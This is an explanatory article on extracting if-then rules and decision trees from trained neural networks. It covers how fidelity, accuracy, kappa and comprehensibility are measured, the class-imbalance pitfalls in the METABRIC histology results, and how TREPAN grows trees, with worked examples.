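# Extracting rules from neural networks: how faithfulness is tested, and whether hidden units need names

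## Networks, rules and what extraction means

Rule extraction is a branch of machine learning that turns a trained neural network into if-then rules or a decision tree that a person can read. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers, and a reader can tell almost nothing from them about why an input leads to one output and not another. Extracted rules describe the same behaviour in a form closer to how people reason.

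The definition of rule extraction has changed little in thirty years. In 1996, Craven defined it as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a comprehensible description that "closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) uses the same wording. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) widens the definition to other kinds of trained predictor but keeps the central requirement that the extracted knowledge reflect the predictor's behaviour with high fidelity. Fidelity measures how closely a rule matches the network's behaviour, so if the network wrongly classifies a tumour as harmless, a rule with perfect fidelity repeats the error.

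### Layers, units and activations

Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, which consist of units in layers. Values enter at the input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer. Every unit after the input layer does the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

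output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The step function gives 1 when the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a sum z, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the right answers. The usual training algorithm relies on the slope of the activation function, and a step has no useful slope, so trained networks mostly use the sigmoid, the ReLU or a similar function.

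A network's encoder is the part that turns an input into an internal representation, and each coordinate of that representation is a latent unit. In a small network, a latent unit is a hidden neuron. In an image network, it may be a convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

### Rules and decision trees

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives a strict definition of when an if-then rule holds for a network. The rule has a condition φ on the input x and a conclusion ψ about the network's output N(x), and it holds only if ψ(N(x)) is true for every possible x that satisfies φ.

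Rules differ in what their conditions can contain. A propositional rule tests inputs one at a time and joins the tests with "and", "or" and "not", as in "if x₁ is between 2 and 5 and x₂ is above 3, then class 1". An oblique rule can test a weighted sum of several inputs, as in "if 2x₁ + x₂ is below 3". Ciatto and colleagues surveyed 132 extraction methods and found that the great majority produce propositional rules, which they attribute to simplicity.

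An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N listed conditions hold. The form is compact, since "at least 3 of these 5" replaces ten separate combinations of three conditions. It also suits neural networks, because a single step unit can compute it. If the unit has N binary inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of 0.5 − M, it switches on exactly when at least M of its inputs are on. Wurm also allows "exactly M" and "at most M" rules.

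A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests. Each test result determines which branch to follow, starting from the root, and the leaf at the end gives the class. Each path from root to leaf is therefore an if-then rule whose conditions are joined by "and". *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) turns trees into formulas by joining all the paths that end in the same class with "or". The result is in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s.

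### Network A, worked by hand

A very small network shows all of this at once. Network A takes two binary inputs and computes XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one input is 1. It has two hidden units and one output unit, all with the step function:

h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

y = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

There are only four possible inputs, so the whole behaviour of the network fits in a table.

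| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Start from the output unit. Its sum is positive only when h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, which gives a rule over hidden units:

IF h1 AND NOT h2 THEN y = 1, ELSE y = 0

To get a rule over inputs, do the same for each hidden unit and substitute. The unit h1 switches on when at least one input is 1, so it computes "x1 or x2". The unit h2 needs both, so it computes "x1 and x2". Put these into the rule and the condition becomes "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)". Multiplying out, and dropping the combinations that can never be true, leaves the disjunctive normal form:

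IF (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2) THEN y = 1, ELSE y = 0

A decision tree that tests x1 and then x2 gives the same formula, since exactly two of its four paths end in 1.

The rule "h1 and not h2" was exact before the substitution began, when nobody had worked out what h1 and h2 stood for. But exactness does not guarantee that a rule explains anything. The rule for network A is easy to interpret because each hidden unit is a familiar function of two inputs. Rules from larger networks are harder to interpret. Al Iqbal's method substitutes the same way, unit by unit, down to the original inputs, and Al Iqbal concedes that the raw result is as incomprehensible as the network itself until a logic program simplifies it.

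The table has no row in which h2 is 1 and h1 is 0, because an input that has both values on also has at least one on. If an experimenter forces the hidden units into that state, the output unit's sum is −1.5 and the output is 0, as the rule "h1 and not h2" predicts. Another rule, "exactly one of h1 and h2", predicts 1. Both rules match the network on every possible input, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by setting the hidden units directly. Internal faithfulness is agreement between the rules and the network's intermediate computation, and researchers test it with this kind of intervention.

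The rule extracted from Network A is exact because the hidden units use a step function. If h1 and h2 use the sigmoid instead, with the same weights and biases, the input (1, 0) gives about 0.62 for h1 and 0.38 for h2. Writing a rule then requires hidden predicates, which are true-or-false conditions made by applying a threshold to latent units. With a threshold of 0.5, "h1 is above 0.5" is true and "h2 is above 0.5" is false, so the old rule predicts 1. But the output unit's sum is 0.62 − 0.38 − 0.5 = −0.26, so the network outputs 0. The same happens at (0, 1), so the rule gives the wrong output for two of the four inputs. Al Iqbal's remedy is to train with a much steeper sigmoid, multiplying the sum by a constant above 100 so that the curve is nearly a step, though a constant of 3 would be enough in this example.

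*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) says the older extraction methods have an "irreducible fidelity gap" because they train a continuous network and then approximate it with a symbolic rule. It proposes instead a type of network that, under suitable conditions, is itself a logical formula. "Irreducible" seems too strong in general, because an exact rule always exists for step units on binary inputs, even if it is only a list of every input that produces a 1. With n inputs, that list can have up to 2ⁿ entries.

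### Where the field began, and what the rules are for

The field grew out of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement using a stored knowledge base, typically rules that engineers wrote down after long interviews. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, called building that knowledge base the hardest and most expensive part. Gallant's alternative, MACIE, replaced the rules with a neural network trained on examples and stored as a matrix of integers. MACIE still justified its conclusions to the user with if-then rules, although its knowledge base contained none.

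A small example from the paper shows how such rules can be derived by arithmetic on a network's weights. Of three possible conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, the one with the highest weighted sum wins. The inputs V1, V2 and V3 count as +1 when true and −1 when false. So far the user has reported only that V2 is true, which puts G3 at 4 and G2 at −3, a gap of 7. The weights of G2 and G3 differ by 1 for V1 and by 1 for V3, so those two inputs can change the gap by at most 2. G2 therefore cannot win whatever the user reports next, which makes "If V2, then not G2" a valid rule about the network.

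Gallant's fuller account of connectionist expert systems followed in 1988, the year to which El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first extraction method. Duch's *Understanding the data* lists among the early papers a 1988 medical diagnosis system by Saito and Nakano, who kept their search for rules manageable by capping the number of conditions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers that met their criteria, with 81 distinct methods between them. Many date from the 1990s. Output then fell, possibly because interest in neural networks fell, and recovered when interpretability became a concern again.

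Explanation is the oldest of several reasons for extracting rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. The law has since added to the pressure for explanation. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) point out in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that the European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

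Others want to check a network before relying on it. Hailesilassie lists verification, hazard mitigation and fault tolerance among the uses of extracted rules, with safety-critical systems in mind. Ciatto and colleagues add the search for inputs that a network gets wrong, or gets right in an unethical way. Extraction can also reveal regularities that a network may have learned from the data but no specialist has written down, a use close to Gallant's own concern.

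These purposes call for different rules. An auditor of a loan-approval network needs rules that reproduce the network's mistakes and biases, while a researcher looking for new medical knowledge would prefer rules that leave such faults out.

### The 1995 taxonomy

Andrews and colleagues also introduced the classification the field still uses. They compared methods by the form of the rules, how much of the network's interior the method uses, the range of networks it suits, the quality of the rules and the computation needed to extract them. The second criterion, which they named translucency, became the standard way to sort methods.

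A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its outputs. Craven and Shavlik described extraction in 1994 as a learning task whose target is the function the network computes. A pedagogical method would give network A the four inputs, record the four outputs and find the XOR rule without examining h1 or h2. The best-known example is TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from a network's outputs. Because such methods don't use the network's internals, they work in principle on any predictor. They make up nearly half of the 132 methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed.

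A decompositional method extracts rules for the network's layers or units and combines them. The substitution in network A is an example worked by hand. DeepRED uses decision trees to do this for networks with several hidden layers.

Eclectic methods use information about a network's internals to help an ordinary rule learner. DEDEC, for example, analyses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance, then learns rules from the most important ones.

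These categories can overlap. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class Gallant's MACIE as decompositional, while Al Iqbal describes Gallant's method as pedagogical. Both descriptions fit when a network has no hidden units, as in Gallant's 1987 demonstration, because a rule for an output unit is then also a rule from inputs to outputs. Al Iqbal's own method fits a decision tree to every unit and merges the trees. Al Iqbal presents it as eclectic, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues class similarly built methods as decompositional.

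For the quality of the rules, the 1995 survey set four criteria:

- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output.
- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct answer.
- Consistency is the degree to which rules extracted after separate training runs make the same predictions.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules; authors usually measure it by the number of rules and of conditions per rule.

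Usage varies, and Wurm, for one, uses "consistent" for a set of rules that do not contradict each other.

### Two questions

Ras and colleagues consider fidelity arguably the most important property of an explanation, but it may not be enough to determine whether rules are faithful to a network. In Network A, the rules "h1 and not h2" and "exactly one of h1 and h2" both have perfect fidelity, yet only one of them describes what the output unit does in every state of the hidden layer.

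The other difficulty concerns what the terms in the rules mean. Ciatto and colleagues count a representation as symbolic only if each of its symbols can be matched to something in the domain. They add that in a distributed representation, where a network spreads information over many units, a single unit is nearly meaningless on its own. By that standard, a rule over unnamed hidden units is hardly symbolic knowledge. But the rule "h1 and not h2" described network A exactly before anyone knew what h1 meant. This leaves open whether the units in a rule need a meaning beforehand, can be given one later, or need none.

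## Measuring how well rules match the network

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, wrote fidelity and accuracy as formulas. Let X be the set of test inputs, h(x) the correct answer for input x, f_N(x) the network's answer and f_R(x) the rules' answer. Then:

fidelity = 1 − Prob{x in X : f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)}

accuracy = 1 − Prob{x in X : f_R(x) ≠ h(x)}

Here Prob means the share of test inputs that meet the condition.

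### Copying errors or correcting them

Zhou's paper is best known for arguing that rules cannot gain both fidelity and accuracy on an input the network gets wrong. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Copying the network's answer raises fidelity but lowers accuracy, and giving the correct answer does the reverse. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 inputs, rules that copy all its answers have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while rules that correct only those ten have 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

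Zhou had encountered this problem with an algorithm from 2003, which produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another. It was unclear which to prefer. Several other researchers had found that their extracted rules generalised better than the network they came from. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's.

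Zhou's remedy is to choose the measures according to what the rules are for. Zhou recommends ignoring fidelity when the goal is an accurate model that people can read and the network is only a step towards it, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Rules that outperform the network are undesirable for the second goal because they misrepresent how it works. Consistency and comprehensibility matter for both.

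Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, restated the argument to cover explainable AI for any opaque model, not only neural networks. Bewley sees no coherent halfway point between the two goals and criticises researchers for training a model towards one and then judging it by the other. The mismatch can be large for agents, which act repeatedly in an environment. In Bewley's example of decision trees that imitated driving policies, the largest trees matched the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

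High fidelity can also accompany poor accuracy. In *CGXplain*, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) extracted rules from a network trained on FICO, a credit-risk dataset. The rules matched the network very closely, but the network was not very accurate.

The accuracy of both the rules and the network is worth reporting because a fidelity score is hard to interpret without it. Accuracy is a poor target, however. Zhou calls it useless when the aim is to explain a network, and Bewley calls it misleading.

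### How much agreement comes from accuracy alone

Let eN be the network's error rate and eR the rules' error rate. The two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most eN + eR of the inputs. They disagree least when their errors coincide as far as possible, which leaves a difference of |eN − eR|. Therefore:

1 − (eN + eR) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |eN − eR|

Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, however differently they work. In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two types of breast tumour using gene activity, and it was 88.2% accurate. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was 91.7% accurate on the same task. The two must agree on at least 79.9% of patients, even though the forest was not extracted from the network.

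If the errors in a two-class task were independent, the expected agreement would be the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

(1 − eN)(1 − eR) + eN × eR

That gives 90.5% for the two 95% accurate models and 81.9% for the network and the forest. Unrelated models often agree more than this, because some inputs are hard for any model.

The same reasoning shows how many of the network's errors the rules reproduce. If c is the share of inputs that both get wrong in a two-class task, they disagree on eN + eR − 2c, so:

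c = (fidelity − 1 + eN + eR) / 2

Dividing c by eN gives the fidelity on the network's errors. Shams and colleagues also predicted whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors. Their network was 95.7% accurate, and the extracted rules had 92.1% accuracy and 92.6% fidelity. The network and the rules were therefore both wrong for about 2.4% of patients, a little over half of the 4.3% the network got wrong. An auditor who used these rules to find the network's mistakes would miss nearly half of them, despite the high overall fidelity.

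One test round of the tumour-type task shows Zhou's dilemma. The rules were 88.8% accurate, the network was 82.5% accurate, and fidelity was 83.7%. By the formula, the rules reproduced only about a third of the network's errors. A clinician who wants a readable classifier would prefer these rules to the network, but the rules are a poor guide to where the network fails.

The bounds can also expose mistakes in published results. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced a method called ECLAIRE and tested it on MiniBooNE, a particle physics task. The paper reports 97.9% accuracy for the network, and 91.4% accuracy and 94.6% fidelity for the rules. With those accuracies, fidelity cannot exceed 93.5%, so at least one figure must be wrong if all three come from the same test inputs. The network's accuracy is the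 most likely error, since the paper gives the same figure, 97.9% ± 0.3%, for a network trained on a different task.

### Class imbalance in the METABRIC histology data

Fidelity is hardest to interpret when one class is rare, as in the tumour-type task, which several later papers reuse. Shams and colleagues took the data from METABRIC, a collection of records on 1,980 breast cancer patients. The network uses the activity of 1,004 genes to predict whether a tumour is ductal or lobular, the two most common types that pathologists identify from tissue images. Of the 1,694 patients with one of these types, 1,547 have ductal tumours and 147 (8.7%) have lobular ones, which are the "positive" class. A rule that always predicts "ductal" is therefore right 91.3% of the time.

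*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with earlier ones on this task. The table combines its results with those of the earlier papers.

| Method | Reported by | Accuracy of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM-D | Shams and colleagues | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| REM-D | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| ECLAIRE | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 88.9% | 89.4% |
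| CGXplain | Geng and colleagues | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| NEUROLOGIC | Geng and colleagues | 90.7% | 92.0% |

All five rule sets are less accurate than the constant rule, which has an accuracy of 91.3%. The constant rule's fidelity is the share of patients for whom the network answers "ductal", which may be quite different. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it would have higher fidelity than the four rule sets with fidelity scores below 91.3%.

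That share depends on how the researchers sampled the patients and trained the networks. Shams and colleagues divided the patients into five groups with the same mix of classes and used each group in turn as the test set, so each test set of about 339 patients had the natural 8.7% of lobular cases. During training, however, they weighted the classes, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues followed the same procedure. Weighting normally makes errors on the rare class count more, so a network learns to predict "lobular" more often. This probably explains why the first network was less accurate than the constant rule, and its lower accuracy does not mean that it had learned nothing.

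The published AUC scores allow an estimate of how often the networks answered "lobular". AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. If it is calculated from only the final yes-or-no answers, AUC equals the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The published scores seem to have been calculated this way. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues released a code library, *REMIX*, with ECLAIRE. Its sample run on a fairly balanced task prints accuracy and AUC for five networks, and the two figures never differ by more than 0.002. An AUC calculated from probabilities would normally be higher than the accuracy.

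On that assumption, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' network, which had 91.2% accuracy and 88.4% AUC, correctly classified about 85% of lobular tumours and 92% of ductal ones. It classified about 15% of patients as lobular, and the figures from Shams and colleagues also give about 15%. The constant rule, which uses no information about the patient, would then have a fidelity of about 85%, so ECLAIRE's 89.4% is only about four points better. NEUROLOGIC's 92.0% comes from a separately trained network, and it is hard to judge without knowing how often that network classified patients as lobular.

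Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues were aware of the imbalance and recommended AUC over accuracy for this task. ECLAIRE's rules had the highest AUC of the rule sets compared, 77.4%, which the researchers took as a sign of higher fidelity. But this AUC was calculated against the true tumour types, so it is a form of accuracy. ECLAIRE and REM-D had the same fidelity, 89.4%.

### Kappa and other finer measures

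The same estimate gives a fuller picture of how ECLAIRE's rules and the network compare. For a typical test set of 339 patients, the counts would be roughly these:

| | Rules answer "lobular" | Rules answer "ductal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network answers "lobular" | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Network answers "ductal" | 16 | 273 | 289 |
| Total | 46 | 293 | 339 |

Per-class fidelity measures agreement separately for each row. The rules agree with the network on 273 of its 289 "ductal" answers, or 94%, but on only 30 of its 50 "lobular" answers, or 60%. The overall score of 89.4% hides this gap because most of the network's answers are "ductal". The 60% figure is more useful to anyone who wants to know what makes the network answer "lobular".

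Cohen's kappa puts the correction for imbalance into a single number. Psychologists have long used it to compare two human raters. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected by chance, then:

kappa = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The value q is the proportion of patients on whom the rules and the network would agree if they gave each answer as often as they do now, but independently. Both would answer "lobular" for (50/339) × (46/339), or 2%, of patients and "ductal" for (289/339) × (293/339), or 74%. So q is about 0.757, and kappa is (0.894 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the constant rule scores 0.

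Kappa does not correct for agreement that comes from accuracy. If two models are each 95% accurate on a task with two equally common classes, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of inputs. With q at 0.5, their kappa is 0.81, a high score for models whose only similarity is that both are usually right. A stricter version replaces q with the agreement expected from independent errors. For ECLAIRE's rules on the histology task, this lowers the score from 0.56 to about 0.41.

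Measuring fidelity only on the inputs the network gets wrong excludes cases where the rules match the network because both are right. On the histology task, ECLAIRE's rules reproduced about 53% of the network's errors and agreed with about 93% of its correct answers. The measure's weakness is the small number of cases, since a network that is 91% accurate makes only about 30 errors in a test set of 339.

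All these measures treat the network's output as a single class, but most networks produce a probability for each class. A network that gives one patient a 51% chance of a lobular tumour and another a 99% chance predicts "lobular" for both, and so do rules that match it. Bewley writes fidelity with a general loss function, which measures how far apart two outputs are and can compare the probabilities directly. The simplest choice is the average absolute difference. Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative, heavily penalises rules that give a very low probability to a class to which the network gives a high one. These comparisons require the rules to have probabilities too. One source is a rule's confidence, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define as the share of training cases meeting the rule's conditions that belong to the class it predicts.

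Hemker and colleagues add a check on which inputs the rules use. When two inputs are correlated, rules can match a network's answers while testing a different input from the one the network relies on. The check ranks the inputs by importance, once for the rules and once for the network, and compares the lists by rank-biased overlap:

(1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₁ is the overlap between the two lists' top entries, A₂ the overlap between their top two, and so on. The constant p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls further down the lists. Hemker and colleagues report overlap 10 to 20% higher and fidelity 1 to 2% higher for their method. The network's ranking comes from SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an answer. Shams and colleagues warn that such methods are fragile, so a low overlap may be due to errors in the ranking rather than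 in the rules.

### How many test inputs, and which ones

A perfect score on a finite test set does not prove perfect fidelity. If rules disagreed with a network on 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 random tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 tests without a disagreement rule out, with 95% confidence, only disagreement rates above about 1%. In general, n tests without a disagreement give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level, so lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests.

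Fidelity scores below 100% are uncertain too. With 339 patients and 89.4% fidelity, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Fidelity on the network's "lobular" answers is 60%, based on about 50 patients, so the margin is about 14 points. Geng and colleagues report 92.0% ± 3.5% for NEUROLOGIC and 89.1% ± 3.6% for CGXplain, where the ± figures show variation across test rounds. The 2.9-point gap is weak evidence that one method is more faithful than the other.

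Tuning can inflate the scores further. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several values of a setting that controls how far the decision trees grow, and reported the rule set that did best on the test data. They did the same for the methods they compared with ECLAIRE. The best of several scores is partly due to luck, so scores on new patients would probably be somewhat lower.

Fidelity also depends on how often each input appears in the test set. The hidden-unit rule for the sigmoid version of network A fails only on (0, 1) and (1, 0). If all four inputs are equally common, its fidelity is 50%. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) make up 90% of the test set, the same rule has 90% fidelity to the same network.

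Choosing test inputs is harder for agents, because what an agent does affects the situations it meets next. Bewley distinguishes three options: situations the original agent meets, situations its readable copy meets when acting on its own, and situations selected for their relevance to a particular question. Each choice can give a different score, because a copy that acts slightly differently soon reaches situations the original never meets. Bewley considers the situations the original agent meets the natural default when the aim is to explain that agent. For a medical network, the equivalent would be the patients it will be used for, who may differ from those in the test set.

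### Why counting rules says little about comprehensibility

Comprehensibility is the hardest to measure of the four criteria from 1995. The usual counts of rules and conditions are easy to compare but can be misleading. Shams and colleagues describe their histology rules as easy for clinicians to audit, citing a median of 137 rules per set. The set with 137 rules averaged 7.7 conditions per rule, or more than 1,000 conditions. The five sets ranged from 6 to 240 rules, although the method and the network's design were the same for all of them.

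Even the counts are not always comparable. Geng and colleagues report an average clause length of 2.7 for NEUROLOGIC on this task and 27.8 for CGXplain, where a clause is a single rule. But the figures for the older methods appear to be totals for the whole rule set. The average they give for ECLAIRE is 74.7, which equals 30 rules times 2.49 conditions per rule. This would match Hemker and colleagues' definition of complexity as the total number of conditions. Dividing CGXplain's 27.8 by its 5.2 rules gives about 5.3 conditions per rule, so NEUROLOGIC's rules are about half as long as CGXplain's rather than a tenth as long.

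Deciding what to count is a deeper problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. They consider the first unreliable, because it is often unclear what counts as one thing and because a complicated item counts the same as a simple one. An M-of-N rule counts as one rule, although it can stand for many combinations of conditions. A test on a weighted sum of 50 inputs may count as one condition, just like a test on a single input.

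The number of rules also doesn't measure how they combine to give an answer. In a decision tree, a reader follows one path to the answer. ECLAIRE combines its rules by voting, so a reader has to find every rule that applies to a patient and compare the totals for each class. Two rule sets of equal size can therefore take very different amounts of work to use.

A direct way to test whether people understand the rules would be to give them the rules and some new inputs, ask them to predict the network's answers, and record their errors and the time they took. Shams and colleagues cite user studies in which feature importance scores, a rival form of explanation, did not necessarily improve people's understanding of a model. They define the comprehensibility of their own rules by the number of rules and their average length.

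Rules over hidden units do well when comprehensibility is measured by size. For network A, "h1 and not h2" has two conditions, while the equivalent rule over inputs has four. The hidden-unit rule therefore counts as more comprehensible, even if the reader does not know what h1 and h2 stand for.

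## Learning rules by querying the network

The rules a pedagogical method extracts from a network depend on which inputs it gives the network and how it fits the rules to the outputs.

### From search to learning

Many early methods searched for rules instead, testing one combination of input conditions after another against the network. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Each of n binary inputs can be required to be true, required to be false or left out, which gives 3ⁿ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

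Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treat rule extraction as a learning problem. A learning algorithm normally has a fixed set of labelled examples, but here the network can label any input on request. Learning theorists call such a source an oracle, and Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, described several kinds of query a learner can make to an oracle. In a membership query, the learner presents one input and receives its class. In a subset query, the learner presents a region of inputs and is told whether all of them belong to a given class.

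The 1994 method learned both conjunctive rules, whose conditions are joined by "and", and M-of-N rules, and it was more efficient than conventional search. It relied on subset queries, which check whether a rule holds for every input that meets its conditions. For example, "if x1 and not x4, then class 1" holds exactly when the network assigns class 1 to every input with x1 true and x4 false. This check is easy for a network with no hidden units but much harder for one with hidden layers. Without hidden units, it only requires setting every input the rule doesn't mention to its least favourable value and seeing whether the weighted sum still passes the threshold.

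For their next algorithm, TREPAN ("trees parroting networks"), Craven and Shavlik switched to membership queries, which each need only one run of the network and work on almost any model. They also replaced rules with a decision tree. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that as a list of rules grows, it becomes harder to find inputs that no rule covers yet. A tree covers every input, so the algorithm only has to find the places where the tree is wrong.

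### How TREPAN grows a tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes the TREPAN algorithm. TREPAN first runs the network on the network's training data and replaces the true labels with the network's predictions. If the network classifies a healthy patient as ill, the tree is trained to predict "ill" for that patient.

The tree starts as a single leaf, and TREPAN repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test and two new leaves. Ordinary tree learners run short of data as the tree grows, because each test divides the remaining examples, and a test four levels down may depend on only a handful. TREPAN generates new inputs to make up the shortfall, and the network labels them. In the 1996 experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test, so if 60 training examples reached a leaf, it generated 940 more.

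To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from its marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. It estimates this distribution by counting frequencies for categorical features and fitting a smooth curve for continuous ones. To reach the leaf, the new input must also satisfy every test on the path from the root.

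Craven gives an example in which an input must pass two tests. The first requires x1 to be above 0.4, and the second requires x1 to be below 0.6 or x2 to be true. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 is true half the time. Among inputs with x1 above 0.4, one third have x1 below 0.6 and half have x2 true. TREPAN picks one of these two conditions to enforce, in proportion to those chances, so it enforces "x2 is true" with probability 3/5. It then draws the remaining values freely, for example x1 = 0.65. This shortcut slightly distorts the sample, making x2 true in 80% of the generated inputs, compared with 75% if inputs were drawn freely and those that failed the tests were discarded.

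TREPAN chooses which leaf n to expand next by the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.02. A leaf that receives 10% and matches on 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first. When Craven replaced this best-first order with growth one level at a time, fidelity hardly changed on six tasks. The main benefit of best-first growth is that a user can stop at any number of tests.

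Two rules stop the tree from growing. The first turns a node into a permanent leaf when nearly all the inputs that reach it seem to get the same answer. The 1996 experiments required 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs did. By the formula in Craven's thesis, that takes 52 inputs, all with the same answer. The second rule limits the number of internal nodes, which are the nodes that contain a test. In the 1996 experiments the limit was 15, the number in a full tree four tests deep.

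### One split worked by hand

Each test in the tree can be an M-of-N condition, which TREPAN builds up from a single test. Take a network with three binary inputs that computes

y = step(a + b + c − 1.5)

so that y is 1 when at least two inputs are on. Suppose the eight possible inputs are equally common. Four of them get a 1 and four get a 0.

TREPAN needs a measure of how well a test separates the two answers. Information gain is the usual one. If a share p of the inputs at a node get a 1, their entropy is

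H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the answers are the same. The gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, weighted by how many inputs go each way.

a, b and c tie for the best single test. If a is on, three of four inputs get a 1, and if a is off, one of four does. The entropy on both sides is 0.81, so the gain is 0.19. Starting from a, TREPAN can add a condition and either keep M the same or raise it by one.

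| Test | Answers if the test holds | Answers if it fails | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | three 1s, one 0 | one 1, three 0s | 0.19 |
| at least 1 of {a, b} | four 1s, two 0s | two 0s | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {a, b} | two 1s | two 1s, four 0s | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {a, b, c} | four 1s | four 0s | 1.00 |

Either change to the first test raises the gain to 0.31. One more step from either result gives "at least 2 of {a, b, c}", which separates the answers perfectly. The search is a hill climb because it accepts a change only if the gain rises. The finished tree has one internal node, whereas a tree with single-input tests would need five. The 1996 paper divides each gain by the entropy of the split itself, which leads to the same choices here.

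TREPAN doesn't use the same feature in two "or"-type tests on one path. Otherwise, generating an input that satisfies the whole path could become a very hard search problem.

### How closely the trees matched

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks. The heart task was to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients, and the voting task was to predict a US representative's party from 15 votes. The other two tasks used DNA. One was to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell begins to read a gene, and the other was to recognise stretches that code for proteins. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. For comparison, the researchers trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, on the true labels.

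The first four columns of figures below come from their experiments. The last two, calculated with the formulas in the previous section, show the fidelity that independent errors would produce and the share of the network's errors that the tree repeated.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Expected from independent errors | Network errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
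| Heart | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 72% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 81% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84% | 83% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Imitating a good network therefore seems to produce more accurate trees than learning directly from the data, at least on tasks where networks do well.

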